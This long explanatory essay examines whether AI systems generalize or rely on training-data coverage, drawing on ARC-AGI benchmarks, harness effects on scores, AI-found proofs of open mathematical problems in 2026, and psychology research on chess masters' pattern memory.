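Chollet tried to build such a test in 2019. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a collection of grid puzzles that each follow a different rule, so that nobody can prepare for a particular one. Language models solved almost none until late 2024, when an OpenAI model solved most. Chollet and his colleagues have since released two harder versions, and AI systems had nearly mastered both by the end of 2026. Chollet accepts that models have got better at new problems, but he thinks developers' training data now covers much of what the first two versions test.

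### A new rule in every puzzle

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colors. Language models usually receive the colors as numbers. The following made-up puzzle is much easier than the real ones. A 0 is an empty cell.

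| | Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | New grid | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0 2 0 | 0 0 0 | 4 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 6 0 1 | 0 0 0 |
| Middle row | 3 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 7 | 4 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 |
| Bottom row | 0 0 0 | 3 2 0 | 4 0 0 | 4 0 7 | 0 8 1 | 6 8 1 |

The rule is that colored cells fall until they land on the bottom of the grid or on another colored cell.

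According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), solvers need only knowledge that children usually have before the age of four, such as ideas about objects and small numbers. The public training puzzles introduce all the necessary concepts. They cover the format and component skills of the hidden test puzzles, but not the procedure for solving any one of them. Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

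### GPT-4o, o3 and Chollet's change of mind

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. GPT-3 scored 0% that year, and GPT-4o, with far more training, still scored only 5% in 2024. Chollet doubted that larger models and more text would ever close the gap. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he and Mike Knoop set up to run the competitions, gives the reasoning in its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The report argues that a model that only predicts text can recall and blend patterns from its training data, but can't solve even an easy problem of a kind it has never seen. The low scores fit this explanation, although having to read the pictures as rows of numbers may also have hurt the models' performance.

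In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the official compute limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase." He said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could, and that everyone would have to update their intuitions about AI. That month he also proposed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

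OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. The rules allow this because those puzzles are meant to teach the format, but it's still training on the test task. Practice probably isn't the whole explanation, because the foundation reports that the newest base models still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after years of material about it had appeared on the web. Extra computation at test time seems to have made the difference. Reasoning models use it to write out and check ideas. The best entries in the 2024 competition reached 53.5% with test-time training, which fine-tunes a model on a puzzle's examples before it answers.

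### Knowledge coverage and a checkable result

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but the puzzles combine several rules or steps and take people about five minutes each, instead of 30 seconds. That year's winning entry, from a team at Nvidia, scored 24%. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on large numbers of machine-made puzzles and added test-time training.

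In their January 2026 report, Chollet and colleagues drew the broader conclusion from 2025 that reasoning models can reliably automate a task if the pretraining data covers enough knowledge of the field and software can check the result. They cite ARC-AGI-2 and the models' successes in mathematics and programming contests as evidence. This claim is weaker than Chollet's earlier one because it accepts that models can solve problems they haven't seen, provided they know the field. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* similarly says that models still depend on training for each kind of task, but that they now learn chains of reasoning and not just answers.

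The thesis explains why progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming. However, Chollet and colleagues don't measure coverage separately from success, so any success in a field with checkable results can count as a sign that coverage was sufficient. They also say that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in this way, but offer no evidence for this.

The same report argues that models now overfit to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 even though the test puzzles are secret. Overfitting normally means that a model has memorized its training examples and fails on new ones. Here the hidden puzzles are so similar to the public ones that thorough practice on one kind prepares a model for the other. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do it:

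1. Ask a model to invent more puzzles of the same kind.
2. Have it solve them, and use software to check the solutions.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
4. Repeat, for millions of puzzles if necessary.

After enough rounds, most hidden puzzles would be close to something in the training data, and the model would hardly need to adapt to anything new. Chollet objects because he wants to measure what a system can do without preparation.

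The evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, which wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" while working on one puzzle. ARC puzzles assign those colors to 3 and 6, but the prompt contained only the numbers and didn't mention ARC or colors. The model had almost certainly been trained on ARC data and recognized the format. But knowing that 3 means green doesn't help much in finding a puzzle's rule, so this doesn't show that familiarity with the benchmark produced the model's score. Chollet and colleagues believe that training on ARC data helps models solve the puzzles, but admit that they can't say by how much, or whether developers did it on purpose.

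They also judged in January that high accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 had become mainly an engineering problem. The competition results of December 4, 2026 support this judgment. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles and that three other teams also passed the 85% target. All the winning systems can run offline, so they don't depend on the largest commercial models. The scores alone don't show whether the systems succeeded through better methods of finding rules or through denser practice on similar puzzles.

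### Solving puzzles without pretraining

Some very small systems solve ARC puzzles without training on web data. The most extreme is CompressARC, a neural network with 76,000 parameters. It starts from random settings for each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle, for about 20 minutes on one graphics card. It searches for the shortest description of the grids, on the principle that a short description must capture the rule. For the puzzle above, for example, "everything falls" is shorter than a list of where each cell ends up.

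| System | What it learns from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Only the puzzle it is solving | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model (7 million parameters) | ARC puzzles | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's small transformer | Training puzzles, and test puzzles with the answers hidden | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | No neural network; searches for short programs | – | 13% |

The last two rows come from Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* and Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. The scores aren't strictly comparable because some are for public test puzzles and others for hidden ones.

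CompressARC's only training data is the puzzle's own examples, so its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that success always comes from similar training data. But people built useful assumptions into these systems. CompressARC treats a puzzle the same way if its colors are swapped, and AlexNot has hand-written detectors for basic patterns. Vakde also notes that every concept in the test puzzles appears in the training puzzles, so his model had practiced the component skills.

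The small systems show that these puzzles can be solved without web-scale training data, but a large language model may still solve them by relying on similar examples in its training data. The small systems score low on ARC-AGI-2, so harder puzzles may require more knowledge. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in 2026, but training from scratch can still include millions of machine-made puzzles.

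### Games with no stated rules

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to make such preparation much harder. It has 135 small games played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. In one game, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket, that another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to copy a picture in the corner.

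Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder and have mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public games shouldn't prepare a model for them. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried not to copy existing games. They also checked their own games against each other. Two games were probably too similar if the designers could find one program that played both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

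Scores depend on how many moves a player needs. For each level, the formula is:

level score = (moves a typical successful human needs / moves the model needs)²

If people need 10 moves and a model needs 20, the model scores 25%. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game is worth only 1/15 of the total. A model that completed only the first level of every game, using four times as many moves as people, would score about 0.4% overall. A model can therefore make some progress and still score very low, and scores can rise more steeply than they would if the foundation counted completed levels.

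The best model at launch scored 0.50%. Soon afterward, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why. In the painting game, Opus had noticed what both keys did by its sixth move but never combined the two facts. Both models also kept mistaking new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and wasted moves testing that idea. Chollet's account of stored programs predicts this kind of error, in which a surface resemblance retrieves the wrong program.

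A model could complete a level without understanding it. Opus completed the first level of another game in 37 moves despite its mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. It kept this theory on the second level, which required pushing shapes into matching places, and got stuck.

### What the two harnesses do

Some of these failures may have been due to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, although it could finish ordinary video games. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

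OpenAI used its own harness, which kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and replaced long histories with summaries, which OpenAI calls compaction. With these two changes, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. When the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

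Chollet welcomed OpenAI's work on this. He told The Decoder that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept it if everyone reported the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes two scores. One uses its standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other uses the provider adapter, which lets a model use its developer's memory features. For OpenAI's models, these are retained reasoning and compaction.

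The choice made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra in September. The table shows its scores on hidden games at four levels of reasoning effort, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored almost as well without extended reasoning as with it. Without extended reasoning, there should be little private reasoning to retain, so compaction or some other feature of the adapter probably helps too.

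OpenAI advertised the 99.9%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many people compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness. The 99.9% is still legitimate, because the adapter contains no hints about the games, and human players can also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The adapter score is a better guide to what Astra can do in normal use, while the standard score is better for comparing companies.

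Newer models have scored higher on both measures. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, according to Faisal. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

### Why the scores rose so fast

Better memory explains the difference between Astra's two columns, but not the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% with the standard harness, which both models used. Astra made better use of the memory it had. ARC Prize found that it invented a shorthand for its notes, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and recorded the rules of each game in the same style. When another harness let it run code, it wrote software for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a route finder, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and checked its predictions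 against what happened. GPT-5.5 had struggled to settle on any theory of a game.

A model could have learned these habits from practice on similar games. ARC Prize states that the games "can't be memorized" because most are hidden. This is true of the individual games, but the foundation itself argued that secrecy didn't stop developers from covering the whole type of task in training for the earlier puzzles. ARC Prize tries to exclude systems that developers have specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data.

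Practice on the public games alone would probably not have been enough to do well on the 55 hidden games, which have different mechanics. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three games and then test them on others. One harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. A developer would need a much wider range of practice games. A model trained on them would have learned how to explore an unfamiliar game and test its guesses, a fairly general procedure even if it applies only to games of this type.

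OpenAI says Astra also set records in computer use, browsing and science. Improvement in so many areas suggests that the model became more capable in general, unless OpenAI prepared it for all of them. Targeted training and general ability probably both contributed to the rise, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even if a model finished the games. It calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules, clear goals and a narrow format. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, largely agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He calls Astra's use of symbolic models of the games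 impressive, says the key question is how robust the ability is, and expects it to work best where results can be checked.

In March 2026, the leading models could already solve many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored below 1% on the new games in ARC-AGI-3. Any general ability they had to handle new problems didn't carry over to this format, although poor memory between moves was part of the reason. But AI systems took about five years to get above 85% on ARC-AGI-1 and only six months to do so on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter. Either models are getting better at adapting or developers are getting faster at covering each new format. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require solvers to come up with new ideas. The first scores will be the most informative because no one will have had time to practice.

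## Proofs of open problems in mathematics

A hidden game can still resemble games that a developer made for practice. Open problems in mathematics offer a stronger guarantee, because no training set can contain a solution that nobody has found. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved dozens of well-known conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis. Their training data could not have contained these specific proofs. According to mathematicians who have looked at them, most of the proofs combine published techniques in new ways. A few rely on constructions that specialists had never seen.

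### Open problems and overlooked papers

A problem can stay on a list of open problems after someone has solved it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks more than a thousand problems that Paul Erdős posed. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and retrieved the answers from existing papers. This was useful, since Bloom had missed the papers, but GPT-5 hadn't solved the problems itself.

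A famous problem is much less likely to have an overlooked solution. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that hundreds of papers and books explore what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true. The mathematicians who wrote them would have noticed a proof. Specialists had also searched hard for a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computers. Aaronson (2026) says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that some of them built their whole research programs around the conjecture.

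Experts can also compare a new proof with earlier attempts. Hours after the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, mathematicians learned of a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had shared privately months before. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a blog post by a number theorist who doubts that Masullo's proof will work, describes his argument as completely different from the AI's, so a leak of the draft wouldn't explain the AI proof.

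It is harder to judge whether a proof is new when the problem is less well known. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 results at once. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) warn in *oai-math-revised* that the write-ups can have incomplete citations. If a model reproduced an old argument without naming its source, readers might mistake it for a new one.

### Known ideas in a new combination

Experts can say most about the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, because several have already read and understood the proof. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the problem with a dial wired to on-off switches. PSI is the startup Physical Superintelligence, whose research system found the proof using an unreleased Anthropic model. In one example there are four switches, each worth 0 or 1, and the dial shows:

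0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a switch is the squared change in the reading when someone flips it, averaged over all settings of the switches. Flipping the fourth switch always moves the dial by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping the first moves the dial by 0.2 if the second is on and otherwise does nothing, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture is that if a dial always reads between 0 and 1, its reading varies noticeably, and its formula never multiplies many switches together, then at least one switch must have a fairly large influence, however many switches there are.

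The dial represents the probability that a quantum computer will answer "yes" after reading parts of a random string of bits. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one by repeatedly reading the most influential bit left, until the rest would hardly change the probability. A quantum computer therefore couldn't answer yes-or-no questions about random strings with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one.

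PSI's system produced a proof on the third day of its run, and it passed a check in Lean, a language that lets software verify every step of a proof. The company says the proof builds on ideas by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Reimer's idea came from a different problem, about how likely two events are to happen for separate reasons. Four specialists who had proved a special case in August told PSI that the proof "draws on and extends several lines of work" and combines them "in a rather magical way". Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years.

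Another result needed even less invention in its overall plan. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI to prove that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe flowing liquids, can break down after a finite time. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they followed a route experts had expected to work. They had a computer construct an approximate solution, then proved that an exact one lies close to it.

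### New objects in familiar strategies

The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, concerns waves that come to a focus. A circular ripple moving inward, for example, can pile up sharply at the center, but only for a moment. According to the conjecture, extreme focusing never lasts, so the focusing at a typical moment is much milder than the worst case. Human mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension in October 2026. Yang (2026) says in the Chinese-language news report *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* that the key to the models' proof was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. Mathematicians often introduce an extra equation to help solve the original one, so the strategy was not new.

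Specialists have used stronger language about OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, part of the October 6 release. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, finding a solution even slightly better than a standard method gives is very hard. Proofs in this area typically turn a possible solution into a long, redundant string of bits, so that a few random checks will catch most errors. The recipe for producing the string is called a code.

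The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages that her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she says that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike either of the two standard ones. This is the clearest testimony that an AI proof contains something new. But she wrote the messages on the night of the release, when she found much of the paper unclear, and a closer reading may show that the code is based on a known construction. In this proof too, the strategy of encoding solutions and testing the code was already familiar.

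### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a 19th-century formula estimates how many there are below any limit. For a limit of one million, it gives about 78,628, and the true number is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, 1,000 in this case. Bernhard Riemann originally stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the points where the zeta function equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the rest of these points lie in a strip, and Riemann conjectured that they are all on its center line.

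Alpöge announced on November 20 that he and Anthropic's Claude had found a proof. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable version. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. Number theory puts a ceiling on a certain weighted sum over the primes.
2. A zero to the right of the center line would push the sum through this ceiling, so there is no such zero.
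3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left of it either.

The last two steps use well-understood methods. The first step is the difficult one, and according to Alpöge, it descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for an easier related problem. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most ten points.

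Repeated zeros depend on derivatives, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The new proof gets a similar effect from a long chain of theta lifts, which are known operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge chose the general approach and says that Claude suggested the length of the chain, which is about the square root of the length of the sum. Part of the inspiration was another AI result, OpenAI's October release, which was only six weeks old. Alpöge credits an argument in it that he recognized as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros.

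Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which links number theory to the study of symmetry. It is still unclear whether the proof also contains a deep new idea, because nobody has yet explained its first step in ordinary mathematical language. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide, reduces the key upper bound to thirteen statements but proves none of them outright. A shorter derivation, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), also leaves out this bound. The proof is not in doubt, because Rubinstein and others checked all of it with several independent programs, and a team at Anthropic has since rewritten it in about 76,000 lines. But the parts that people can follow so far are mostly familiar, and any new idea is probably in the rest.

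The table applies the levels of coverage from the baker problem to two of the proofs.

| Level of coverage | Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Same item | No known proof | No known proof |
| Close variant | A special case from August 2026, possibly too recent for the training data | The easier relative that Stepanov's method solves |
| Same task | Many proofs about similar polynomials | Many proofs about zeta functions |
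| Same procedure | The separate ideas of Lovett, Zhang and Reimer, but not their combination | Stepanov's method, but not a version for whole numbers |
| Component skills | Standard tools for analyzing such polynomials | Theta lifts and other tools of modern number theory |

In both cases, the training data probably covered the component skills and the task, but only parts of the procedure. The models had to supply the rest, with some human help.

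### Recombination and search

Critics can explain these results as recombination plus massive search. On this account, a model that has absorbed most of published mathematics tries known techniques in an enormous number of combinations, and a proof checker identifies the one that works. This fits Kambhampati's description of reasoning models as learning from guesses that pass a check. It also fits Chollet's thesis that models can automate a field if they cover enough of its knowledge and its results can be checked.

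Persiflage describes discovery as a search through Jorge Luis Borges's fictional Library of Babel, an image borrowed from the mathematician Daniel Litt. The library contains every possible book and therefore every possible proof. In this image, Alpöge found the book with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and took it off the shelf. Persiflage later agreed with a reader that this wording gives Alpöge too little credit.

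But nearly every book in that library is gibberish, so the difficulty is finding the right one. Suppose a proof needs five techniques out of 10,000, in the right order. There are 10²⁰ possibilities, and a computer testing a million a second would need about three million years to try them all, even if it could fill in the details of each instantly. A proof checker doesn't solve this problem, because it can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps prove the theorem.

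Real searches were far smaller. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's October results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each, which they very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. The models must therefore have been good at choosing which ideas to try. Judging which techniques suit an unsolved problem is a broad skill that goes well beyond filling in a template, even if, as a defender of the coverage view can say, the models learned it from the many published proofs in their training data.

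The same model failed on most of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. The 372 results represent about 9% of them, and some cover only special cases. If the model mainly solved problems for which the literature already contained the right techniques, that would be good evidence for the critics. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

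Some results also contradicted what experts believed. The work needed to multiply two square tables of numbers grows as the number of rows raised to a power called ω. Many computer scientists were confident that ω is 2, so that doubling the number of rows would multiply the work by about four. In November, OpenAI's models proved that ω is 9/4, so the work increases almost fivefold. Aaronson wrote the next day, in the blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), that he had never expected proving ω is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, perhaps the most famous open problem in computer science. The models also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which hundreds of papers had assumed.

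A system that only blended the opinions in its training data would have gotten both questions wrong. A system could still have reached the right answers by combining published techniques, but Aaronson's surprise suggests that no known technique looked adequate for ω.

### Can a system that learns from examples make discoveries?

In June 2026, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued more generally that generative AI trained by supervised learning can't make discoveries. In supervised learning, a model adjusts its parameters to match examples of good output, so someone must already have produced that output. To discover something, a system has to try something none of the examples show and learn from the result that it works.

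Sutton's own example of a discovery is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators at first thought the move might be a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. AlphaGo had first learned by imitating human games, then improved by playing against itself. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that Alpöge and Claude's proof may be the equivalent of move 37 for mathematics.

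The proof doesn't refute Sutton's argument, which is about models trained only on examples. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, objected that Sutton defines language models too narrowly. Developers also train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which can reward a successful attempt that no person ever wrote, so this training goes beyond imitation in the way Sutton requires. Sutton may be right about models trained only on examples, but his argument doesn't apply to the models people now use for mathematics.

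But reinforcement learning doesn't settle the dispute over coverage. A model that has practiced on thousands of theorems has in effect produced its own training data, and may have learned from it when to construct an auxiliary equation or a new code. Kambhampati could call this compiled retrieval, but the term would then have to cover applying what the model learned from solvable problems to one that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years.

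Human mathematicians also recombine known ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they keep reusing. One of his is replacing a geometric shape with a related object from another field. He found this trick, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He still called the solutions deeply creative.

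If a proof that recombines known mathematics didn't count as a discovery, much of the best human mathematics wouldn't count either. In March 2026, eight months before the proof, Tao said that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that seemed unrelated. A new connection is a recombination of known mathematics, and Tao counted it as a breakthrough before anyone knew that an AI would be involved.

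## Chess masters and whether people are held to the same standard

Like mathematicians, chess masters reuse what they know. Psychologists have found that they rely on a huge store of familiar patterns, and that people often miss a solution they have just read if the new problem looks different. Critics who count such habits against neural networks may therefore be holding them to a standard that people don't meet either. Relying on stored patterns doesn't rule out understanding, but people and models may still not generalize equally well.

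### Five seconds at a chessboard

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players a position from a real game for about five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it. Masters typically placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly, far more than weaker players. When he studied how players chose their moves, he found that masters were better at picking moves worth considering, but didn't consider more moves or look further ahead.

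Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner.

| Player | Pieces placed, middle game (24–26 on the board) | Pieces placed, endgame (12–15 on the board) | Second set of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 8 | 81% |
| Strong amateur | 8 | 7 | 49% |
| Beginner | 4 | 4 | 33% |

They also tried boards with the pieces placed at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master didn't simply have a better memory.

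Even real positions could be too unfamiliar. Some in the first set came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master complained that he couldn't get the "sense" of them. The second set had no such positions, and his score rose from 62% to 81%.

The master recognized four of the nine games in the second set. He placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those games and 79% in the others. Having seen a game before hardly helped him, so he must have been using something that many games share.

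Chase and Simon called these shared patterns chunks. They filmed the players and timed the gap between placing one piece and the next. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other usually belonged together, such as a chain of pawns. Pieces separated by a longer pause were related only slightly more often than chance would predict. People can keep only about five things in mind at once, so a master who remembers 20 pieces is probably remembering groups of four or five.

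Simon and his colleagues estimated that a master knows about 50,000 chunks, roughly as many as the words a college-educated person knows.

### How specific the patterns are

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought 50,000 chunks was too high an estimate. If players can use one stored pattern for both colors and anywhere on the board, they need far fewer. A chunk would then be more like a general idea, such as "a pawn defends a bishop", than a picture of particular squares.

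Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, describe two experiments by Pertti Saariluoma. In one, he swapped two quarters of the board. Players remembered the moved quarters even less well than random positions, though they may have ignored those quarters because they looked odd. In the other, he combined quarters from four different games and kept each in its usual place. Players remembered these boards about as well as real ones, although the position as a whole made no sense.

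Gobet and Simon tested recall of chess positions flipped left to right. Flipping preserves the attacks and defenses and, apart from the rules on castling, the position's value to each side. A program that had learned chunks from grandmaster games recalled 65% of the pieces in normal positions but 53% in flipped ones. Twenty-five human players also did worse on flipped positions. Gobet and Simon concluded that chunks are mostly tied to particular squares, which supports the higher estimate.

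Renaming the terms in planning puzzles had a similar effect on language models. But the chess experiments tested memory, and a master could presumably still play a mirrored position well.

Stronger players also remember random boards slightly better than weaker ones, so the famous result needs correcting. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled more than the weakest in 12. The exception was Chase and Simon's own study, which had only one player at each level. A player rated 400 Elo points above another, who should score about 91% in games between the two, recalls about one more piece on a random board and five more on a real one. Gobet and Simon explain that random boards sometimes contain familiar groups of two or three pieces by chance, and masters know more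 of these groups.

### Patterns with slots

Chunks of four or five pieces don't fully explain how chess masters remember positions. Masters can recall several boards shown one after another, and doing an unrelated task between seeing a position and recalling it barely affects their memory. A player who could hold only about five small chunks in mind should do badly in both cases.

Gobet and Simon, in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, therefore proposed that frequently recurring patterns develop into templates. A template has a fixed core and slots for details that vary, like the template for the baker problem, which has slots for numbers. One template their program learned had 13 pieces in its core, including a white knight and a black bishop on particular squares. It had slots for details such as what was on g1 and where a white rook was. For one board, the program filled in a king on g1, a rook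 on e1 and three other pieces, which gave it 18 pieces from a single pattern.

Filling a slot in a template takes about a quarter of a second, compared with about eight seconds to learn a new chunk, so a master who recognizes a template can take in most of a board almost at once. In an experiment with 20 players, masters remembered about as much after one second as players one class below them did after ten. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* notes that researchers still debate how experts gain their advantage, and that templates are one proposed explanation.

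Chase and Simon also wrote that as a chess master's skill develops, "fast, unconscious perceptual processing" replaces slow, deliberate reasoning. Kambhampati similarly describes the training of reasoning models as compiling reasoning into retrieval.

### Missing a solution in another guise

Chess masters show how much people can do with familiar patterns. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) studied how well people use a familiar idea in an unfamiliar setting.

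In one experiment, students were asked how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumor with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumor would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would do nothing to the tumor. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. Only 8% of students who got no help thought of this.

Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode under a large force but not under a small group, so he sends small groups down different roads to arrive at the same time. The tumor problem has the same solution, with rays in place of soldiers. The table shows how many students then solved it.

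| What students had read | Told that a story might help? | Solved it |
|---|---|---|
| No story | – | 8% |
| Fortress story and two unrelated stories | No | 20% |
| Fortress story and two unrelated stories | Yes | 92% |
| Fortress story only | No | 41% |

The groups in the middle two rows had only 15 and 12 students, but the difference in their results is too large to be due to chance. Poor memory can't explain it, because both groups recalled the fortress story equally well. Gick and Holyoak think perhaps only one of the 15 students without a hint noticed the connection. The procedure was covered by what these students had just learned, but most failed to recognize that it applied.

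However, the students could use the solution once a hint prompted them to look for it, while GPT-4 still failed most of the renamed planning puzzles after researchers had explained every term. GPT-4 therefore had trouble applying the procedure as well as recognizing it.

The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4, because the tumor problem needs one idea while a plan needs every step to be right. In a 1974 study that Gick and Holyoak cite, people also had trouble with multi-step puzzles, and solving one river-crossing puzzle didn't help them with a related one unless researchers told them which parts corresponded. Newer models are much less sensitive to renaming, so the contrast may not apply to them.

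### The double-standard objection

Suppose a language model solved chess problems by recognizing 50,000 stored patterns and filling in their slots. Psychologists describe chess masters in much the same way, and nobody concludes that masters don't understand chess. If retrieval is part of expertise in people, a critic can't show that a model lacks understanding just by showing that it retrieves templates.

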